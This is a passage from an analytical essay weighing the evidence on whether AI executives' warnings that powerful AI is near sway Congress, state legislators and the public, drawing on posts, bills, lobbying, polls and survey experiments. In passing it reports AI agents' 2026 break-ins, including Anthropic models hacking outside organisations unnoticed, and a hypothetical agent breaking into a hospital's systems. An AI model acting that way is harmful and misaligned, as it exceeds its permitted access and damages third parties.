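That comparison is weaker than it looks. When a model pairs two series in the same week, the statistical strength of the link is about the same whichever one it treats as the cause, and here the two results were almost equally significant (p = 0.003 and 0.002). The percentages differ largely because Congress's count is much smaller than the public's and varies more relative to its average. Schiff's second model is better evidence on direction, because it includes all three groups and tests whether posts from the previous two weeks predict those in the current week. The public's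 past posts helped to predict those of Congress, accounting for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in them, but Congress's past posts did not help to predict the public's.

Schiff's numbers don't quite establish the conclusion that the public influences Congress only when it talks about AI's economic side. Congress posted about AI ethics only twice a week on average, so the estimate for ethics is imprecise. The gap between 13 and 20 per cent could also easily be due to chance.

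The result for competition is more useful here. Over the three years, the share of congressional AI posts that mentioned it grew from almost nothing to about a quarter, with no detectable link to the public or the *Times*. Talk of a race with China evidently reached Congress some other way. Schiff suggests it came from military and foreign policy experts. It may also have come from executives, but the study did not count their statements separately, and people who work in AI were presumably among those posting with the hashtag. The study also leaves out elections and focusing events.

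A Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), does sort articles by who wrote them. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and company authors co-wrote the other four.

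Eleven articles were mainly about long-term risk, including threats to humanity. Academics working alone wrote eight of them, people from companies working alone wrote one, and politicians wrote none. Most of the politicians' articles did not have risk as a main theme. The academics who warned about long-term risk included mathematicians, economists and philosophers, but no computer scientists, and one person wrote all four of the mathematicians' articles. After ChatGPT came out, articles about short-term risks such as bias increased much more than articles about long-term risks.

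So in Sweden, executives did not lead the debate in print. The sample is tiny, though, and the columns of the table that sorts risks by author do not quite add up. Newspapers may also prefer opinion pieces by professors to those by people with a product to sell. Executives need a Swedish opinion page less than professors do, because Altman or Amodei can reach the same readers through a news story about a Senate hearing.

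### What members of Congress say about AGI

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post from January 2026, covers all 535 members of Congress. It used Anthropic's model Claude to search for members' statements on AI and score them. It counts roughly 20 members, about 4 per cent, who take AGI seriously, with no clear difference between the parties. Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members. Most of the rest talked about China, and the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China.

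That is a small number of converts after nearly three years of testimony from Altman, Amodei and others. The count is also rough, because it depends on which quotations a model found and how it scored them. It is valuable as a baseline because the post came out before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before the summer's break-ins. Someone could repeat the exercise with the same instructions to see how far members' views have changed.

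Scores and keyword counts are less reliable for speeches that contain more than one idea. In June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi showed his clip of a rogue AI army, then said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to the transcript published by US Congress (2025). A program could reasonably classify this under loss of control, competition or both. The choice matters because the loss-of-control framing favours limits on American companies, while the competition framing is usually an argument against them.

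A count of statements also doesn't show where members got their ideas. At the same hearing, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now", and Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. The quotations in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* show that both were responding to Mark Beall, a witness who did not run an AI company. Jack Clark of Anthropic also testified, so a study comparing members' language before and after his appearance would have attributed Beall's influence to Anthropic.

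Through close reading, Leach noticed a pattern that word counts miss: senators tended to drop the qualifications from what executives told them. Altman said in May 2023 that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that OpenAI's systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". Two months later Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Senators may drop hedges about dates too, so that "possibly within two years" becomes "in two years" in a floor speech. Leach gives examples but no totals, so nobody knows how often senators drop qualifications.

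### Bills, lobbyists and comments

Counts of AI bills depend heavily on how an AI bill is defined. Congress considered 173 pieces of legislation that focused on AI or contained language about it in 2019 and 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The counts of 75 and 150 AI bills for the next two Congresses must rest on a narrower definition. Treating the three figures as one series would misleadingly suggest that interest in AI collapsed and then recovered when ChatGPT came out. The first figure also shows that Congress was already considering many bills that mentioned AI years before Altman testified.

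A total also mixes very different kinds of bills. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm updated in August, has one section for civil liberties and consumer protection and another for restrictions on developers and deployers. Only the second is close to what Amodei was asking for. The state totals have the same problem, since the roughly 600 bills Kim analysed covered everything from hiring software to deepfakes. A single member can introduce a bill in an afternoon, so the number that get out of committee is probably a better measure of serious interest. On that measure, the House's eleven AI bills of summer 2026 are stronger evidence of interest than a much longer list of introductions.

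AI lobbying grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

These numbers fit the capture account, but they also fit others. A company will hire lobbyists when it wants a law, fears one, or merely expects one. American disclosure forms list the subjects a lobbyist worked on and the total fee, but not whether the client wanted a rule to be stricter or weaker. This gap matters because, according to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

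Their interviews cover some of what the forms leave out. The researchers showed AI policy experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, ahead of direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). The experts' examples of agenda-setting were mostly arguments against regulation: that America must win a race with China, that safety comes at the expense of innovation, or that open models drive growth. They also mentioned companies' voluntary safety policies, which can become legislators' default starting point.

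Executives' status came up in seven interviews. One expert thought that politicians adopt industry's views partly because they want to be near "the cool tech CEO". If so, an executive's forecast might persuade a minister regardless of the evidence for it. But the number of interviews shows only how many experts noticed an influence, not how much effect it had, and experts who were not present can only guess what persuaded an official.

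Comments to federal agencies are one of the few written records of industry's arguments alongside everyone else's. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each one cited. A comment of typical length cited about four sources if it came from a business and more than nine if it came from a university or civil society group. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more laws and government documents than their members did.

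This fits poorly with the informed-warning account, which assumes that companies know most about AI and pass that knowledge on. In this setting they gave officials fewer sources to look up. It also fits poorly with one version of the capture account, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses rely more on assertion or on their own authority, and a chief executive's claim that powerful AI is near is usually an appeal to that kind of authority. Still, citation counts don't measure quality, and an agency could find an unpublished test result more useful than nine references. Companies also brief officials privately, and Amodei and Altman seem to have presented their most striking evidence that way.

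### Several causes in the same few weeks

Even with perfect counts of everything legislators said, a researcher would find it hard to know what an executive's claim had contributed, because other things that draw attention to AI tend to happen at about the same time.

| Week | What happens | Legislators' statements on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing unusual | 40 |
| 2 | Nothing unusual | 40 |
| 3 | A company releases a powerful model | 50 |
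| 4 | The press reports that an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers | 70 |
| 5 | A chief executive publishes an essay saying that superhuman AI is a year away | 90 |
| 6 | The election campaign begins | 90 |

Legislators averaged 50 statements a week before the essay and 90 afterwards, so a simple comparison would attribute a rise of 80 per cent to the essay. But the count had already risen by 10 in week 3 and by 20 in week 4. If it was going to rise by another 20 anyway, as more legislators heard about the hospital, the essay had no effect. If interest in the hospital was about to fade and the count would have dropped back to 50, the essay was responsible for 40 of the 90 statements in week 5. The table is consistent with both explanations because nobody can observe what the count for week 5 would have been without the essay.

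The actual events of 2026 are also hard to separate by date. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, the launch of Claude Fable 5, Amodei's essay and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two models all fell within about ten days in June. In the autumn, executives called for a slowdown, but members of Congress also had other reasons to talk about AI. Rep. Casar's office wrote to Speaker Johnson asking for hearings because Anthropic's models had hacked outside organisations three times and the company had failed to notice for months. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* had predicted that the midterm campaigns might renew interest in AI-generated media.

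More weeks of data do not necessarily help, because a statistical model can separate the effects of two events only if they sometimes happen apart, and companies have reasons to publish essays near launches. One event can also cause the other. Amodei wrote his September essay partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, so any effect the essay had was partly an indirect effect of the attack.

One possible study would use only claims made in quiet weeks. A researcher would list every claim by a leading executive since 2023 that powerful AI is near, discard those made within two weeks of a major launch, incident, election or vote, and compare how many statements legislators made about AI in the week before and the week after each remaining claim. Perhaps 8 of 40 claims would remain. If the number of statements normally changes by about 15 from one week to the next, the average change across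 8 claims would be uncertain by about 5 (15 ÷ √8). The study could then detect an effect of 10 or more statements but would probably miss an effect of 5. Claims made in quiet weeks may also be the less important ones.

A better design compares legislators with each other. Suppose members briefed by an executive went from 4 statements a month to 10, while similar members who had no briefing went from 3 to 7. Both groups experienced the same launch, break-in and campaign, which presumably explain a rise of about 4. The briefed members' count rose by 6, so this design attributes the other 2 to the briefing. Committee membership could stand in for briefings, since only some members attend hearings where an executive testifies. *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of congressional committee hearings, is useful here because researchers can use it to analyze individual members and witnesses as well as whole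 hearings.

The researcher should also separate how often people talk about AI from how they talk about it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments from 2023 to April 2026, does this by measuring both the share of all speeches that are about AI and work and the share of AI speeches that are about work. An executive's essay on superhuman AI might raise the share of AI speeches that say such AI is close without changing the share of all speeches that are about AI. Checking who first used a distinctive phrase would also help.

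Comparing legislators also has a weakness, because executives choose whom to brief. They may pick members who were already becoming interested in AI and would have said more about it anyway. To avoid this, if more members want a briefing than an executive has time for, researchers could choose among them at random, then compare how much the briefed and unbriefed members say about AI over the following months.

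## Experiments and surveys on voters and legislators

Researchers can easily assign survey respondents at random to read different messages and then compare their answers to the same questions, which is hard to do with executives' briefings. However, reading a few paragraphs on a screen is a much weaker exposure than three years of headlines, and most of these experiments measure opinions about AI rather than political decisions.

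### A date for job-replacing AI

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, ran the most direct test of an imminence claim. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Only the forecast date differed between these groups (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no forecast.

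Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how confident they were, and rated how much they worried about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

Forecasts of nearer dates did not generally make people more worried or raise support for any of these policies. As a group, people who read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than those who read none, but they wanted the same policies. In Kingdon's terms, the forecasts slightly changed how people saw the problem but did not increase support for any of the solutions.

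In the group-by-group results, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, although psychologists would normally expect a nearer danger to feel more concrete and so more alarming. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang think 2060 may have seemed more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, executives who give nearer dates make their warnings more urgent but also easier to dismiss.

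That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether readers believed the forecasts. The apparent difference between the 2060 and 2026 texts may also be chance. For example, if the 2060 text raised worry by six points and the 2026 text by four, only the first effect might be statistically significant, even though the two-point gap between them could easily be chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, comparing two groups of that size would miss a real difference of five percentage points more than half the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of nearer dates, but weak evidence against a small one.

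The survey tested only forecasts about jobs, attributed to unnamed experts, and the policies it asked about were mostly remedies for unemployment. It did not ask about safety tests for frontier models, and a participant could reasonably see no connection between such tests and a forecast that AI will replace nurses in 2026.

A repeat of the experiment today might find more belief in the near date but still no change in policy preferences. In 2024 the 2026 date may have sounded absurd to people who knew AI only as a chatbot that made things up. By March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and seven in ten thought it would reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People who have been surprised once may take the next forecast of a near date more seriously, but people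 who already expect AI to cut jobs learn less from being told so again.

### Support for regulation before and after September 2026

Americans supported AI regulation well before the chief executives called for a slowdown. In February and March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent thought it had done too much. In August, 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

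Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best poll for measuring change because it compares answers over time. In October 2026, 66 per cent of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Those ten months included Mythos, the break-ins by AI agents, Amodei's essays, the September appeals and most of an election campaign. If together these raised support by six points, the executives' claims probably contributed only a small part of the increase, unless something else was lowering support at the same time.

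Public opinion has not moved steadily against AI as the technology has improved. Gallup (2026) found that 39 per cent of Americans believed AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025 but close to the 40 per cent recorded in 2023, the year of the first warnings.

By the autumn, the public shared the executives' fears. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. A Quinnipiac University poll at the end of September found that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself becoming a threat. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted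 to slow development, not stop it. That is close to Amodei's position, but a poll cannot show whether people got this view from him, from news of the break-ins or from films.

The public supports AI regulation but gives it low priority. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to deal with AI, but still ranked it below inflation and the economy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A politician loses very little by ignoring something that two-thirds of voters want but few vote on, even with midterm elections weeks away.

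### Warnings about jobs, electricity and extinction

Other experiments tested the tone of a message instead of its date. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic one, and combined the two in the balanced one. Each version also included a promise of matching policies.

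Even in the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how much each statement changed responses relative to the control group, in percentage points.

| | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses when explaining why | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |

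The pessimistic statement made people keener on intervention in general, but not clearer about what form it should take. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two made them less willing. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, which may have swamped the effect of short statements from a fictional politician.

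Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have good reason to avoid campaigning on AI. Parties usually campaign on issues that energise their own side, but reading about AI moved people towards the moderate petition or discouraged them from signing at all. This conclusion fits 2024 better than 2026, when candidates did campaign on data centres and AI.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found effects on support for a specific rule, although they studied AI's electricity use, not superhuman AI. They gave 2,142 Americans a positive text about AI saving energy, a negative text about AI consuming as much energy as whole countries, or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points and the positive text raised it by 21.

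Their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved only about a fifth as much. It rose by 5 points after the negative text, from a control average of 42, and fell by 4 after the positive one. The fall could be due to chance. The rise counts as significant because Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction in advance and tested only for that. A standard test would narrowly miss the usual threshold. So a message can greatly change what people believe about AI but have only a small effect on the rules they want.

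The negative text mentioned only energy, but it also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity in general, by about 10 points. People seem to have one overall opinion of AI that bad news on any subject can worsen. An executive's warning about pathogens might therefore slightly help a bill about chatbots or data centres.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, as Kayser-Bril and other critics of the industry suspect. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Each participant read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, five about present harms such as bias, five about benefits, or none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause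 a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely throughout.

This is good evidence against the distraction argument about voters. It is less reassuring about legislatures, because a survey respondent can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, while a committee that spends months on one may not have time for the other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and a petition, but the main text of their article reports only the effects on how people rated the risks.

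Campaign designers have tested the same question. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, and they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. In the summer of 2026, a research firm played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions on a dial. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the version that worked for both groups started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the break-in at Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes.

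Dial testing shows which sentences people like, not whether they would support a bill afterwards, so this is the weakest evidence here. But the result matches what legislators have done by instinct. Blumenthal turned Altman's warning about extinction into a question about jobs within minutes of quoting it, and the sponsors of the 2026 bills talked mostly about incidents.

### Leading China or controlling AI

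Polls seem to disagree about whether voters accept the race with China as a reason to avoid regulation. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly agrees with the White House that the country is in a race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Americans said in June 2026 that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The share was 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats.

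The disagreement mostly disappears when people have to compare goals. In the poll Ortutay and Sanders report, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) made people choose. A majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than others.

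The race argument, that regulation would make America lose its lead in AI, has another difficulty with the public because few Americans believe their country is ahead. Pew found that 36 per cent think China is already more advanced, while only 12 per cent think the United States is.

The main experiment on this framing, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, was done before ChatGPT. Americans read one of three short news articles or none. The first article quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third made the same argument but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

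The official's article and Hawking's had little effect, while Musk's reduced agreement that the country should invest more in military AI. The researchers changed the speaker and the words together, so either could have caused the drop, and the result does not prove that a technology executive makes a good messenger. Musk's article was also about war between countries, not about how soon AI would arrive. The study suggests that an appeal to beat China may not win over many voters who were not already convinced. Respondents also did not see investing in military AI and cooperating with China as opposites, and their support for one was almost unrelated to their support for the other.

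### Distrusted messengers

Young Americans tend to distrust the executives making these claims. In August 2026 a CNBC and Generation Lab survey asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69 per cent did not trust Altman, 70 per cent Musk and 71 per cent Zuckerberg. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35 per cent. About three-quarters did not trust Amodei, who has warned about AI more than any of them, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Amodei is less famous than Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, and some respondents may have said they did not trust him because they did not know who he was.

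People distrust other institutions as well as AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust in institutions to use AI responsibly, the share of people who trust them minus the share who distrust them. AI companies scored −14, better than large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government. So when Amodei asks Washington to regulate Anthropic, he is asking for supervision by an institution that people trust less than AI companies. Independent regulators could avoid this problem, since Navigator Research found that Americans would most like independent experts from outside both government and the industry to regulate AI.

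Most Americans can accept the executives' warnings and still have little trust in the executives. The two polls asked different people, but they also asked about different things. Someone who doesn't trust Altman to act responsibly can still believe him when he says that his product is dangerous, and holding both opinions is a good reason to want regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to support regulation, while trust in technology firms makes no significant difference. A distrusted executive could therefore still increase support for rules by making people think AI is riskier. But the link between perceived risk and support is a correlation, and people who already wanted regulation may be quicker to call AI risky.

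The experiments so far provide little evidence on whether the messenger matters. Brodeur and colleagues attributed each of their texts to either a scientist or a journalist, and the choice affected only one of the many answers, about AI-enabled fridges. But scientists and journalists are both describing someone else's product. A more informative experiment would attribute the same warning to a chief executive and to an independent scientist. Unlike the scientist, the executive has shares to sell and also seems to be speaking against a financial interest.

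### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, Schiff and Schiff ran an experiment on state legislators in the United States. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI, and randomly assigned which of six versions each one received. They also surveyed state legislators that winter.

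Some versions told a story about, for example, growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. The researchers recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

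Stories raised engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the control email, and expert information raised it by about as much. Emails about economics and geopolitics did no better than emails about social and ethical harms, in either party. Both results surprised Schiff and Schiff, because policymakers say they want more expertise on AI and usually talk about it as a matter of innovation.

A 30 per cent increase means that if 10 in every 100 legislators had responded to the control email, for instance, 13 in every 100 would have responded to a story. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were significantly more likely to engage. So were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, which often needed the information less.

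The emails contained no forecast that powerful AI was near, so they do not show how such a claim affects legislators. They do show that a good anecdote can get legislators' attention as easily as a fact sheet, which could help both executives who tell stories about the future and their critics. They also suggest that legislators can take an interest in AI without hearing about China. The race framing became dominant in Washington, but it had no special effect on state legislators when they first learned about AI.

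Surveys of local officials found a larger change of opinion than any of these experiments. The share who supported government regulation of AI rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). That is three times the rise that Navigator Research found among the public during 2026. Most of the officials felt ill-informed about AI, so many may not have had firm views to begin with.

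ChatGPT's release, the open letter calling for a pause and Altman's first Senate testimony all came in late 2022 or the first half of 2023. The timing is suggestive, but it also means that two surveys cannot separate the effects of the three events. City and county officials could try ChatGPT, so they may have learned that AI was improving quickly without hearing it from an executive. They also do not regulate frontier models, so they could support regulation without committing themselves to anything.

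### From a click to a vote

Survey answers can overstate people's willingness to act. In a study by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a real petition about AI on Change.org, but about 3 per cent did, although signing takes perhaps a minute. Some of the drop came from the study's design, because the polling company allowed the link to the petition only at the end of the survey, when people may have lost interest.

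In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people to change their minds or to act, for example by signing a real petition or donating money. The models succeeded at both, but how well they changed attitudes had no detectable correlation with how well they changed behaviour. If the same is true of executives' warnings, giving near dates for powerful AI might still affect political action, even though Menon and Zhang found that such dates left policy preferences unchanged, and a message that does change preferences might produce no action.

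Whether a legislator clicks a link is weaker evidence of how they will vote than a voter's survey answer is of whether they will sign a petition. Clicking is private and takes a second, while voting is public, can annoy party leaders or donors, and happens only if someone schedules it. The effect of persuasion also depends on how many votes a bill already has. Suppose a warning wins over five senators. A bill with 52 supporters would then have 57, still short of the 60 it normally needs, but a bill with 57 would have 62 and could pass. An experiment that measured average support would show the same five-point effect in both cases.

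Averages can also understate a message's effect on a legislature. If an essay by Amodei convinces one legislator in a hundred to write a bill and has no effect on the other 99, the average barely changes, but the legislature now has a bill to consider. California's SB 1047 started with one state senator. Averages are less misleading for voters, because persuading one in a hundred shifts only about 1% of the vote.

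There are other reasons politicians and officials might respond to executives' claims when voters do not. Legislators' jobs require them to have positions on new subjects, and those who feel ill-informed have a reason to open the email. Executives also give officials evidence that voters never see, such as a private demonstration of an unreleased model. And officials, unlike voters, expect blame for disasters they failed to prevent.

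Fear of blame can also make officials more receptive than voters to arguments about the race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers treat AI leadership as a matter of national security, they turn an ordinary policy choice into a question of national survival, and regulation becomes nearly impossible to defend. Unlike a voter who chooses stricter rules over beating China in a survey, a senator who makes the same choice might have to explain it if China wins.

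The evidence does not yet establish that legislators are easier to influence than voters. Schiff and Schiff emailed legislators and counted clicks, while Menon and Zhang showed voters forecasts and asked for their opinions on policy. The emails and forecasts also had almost nothing in common. Voters might have clicked on the story about Robert Williams too, and legislators might have responded as little as voters did to the forecast that AI would replace nurses by 2026.
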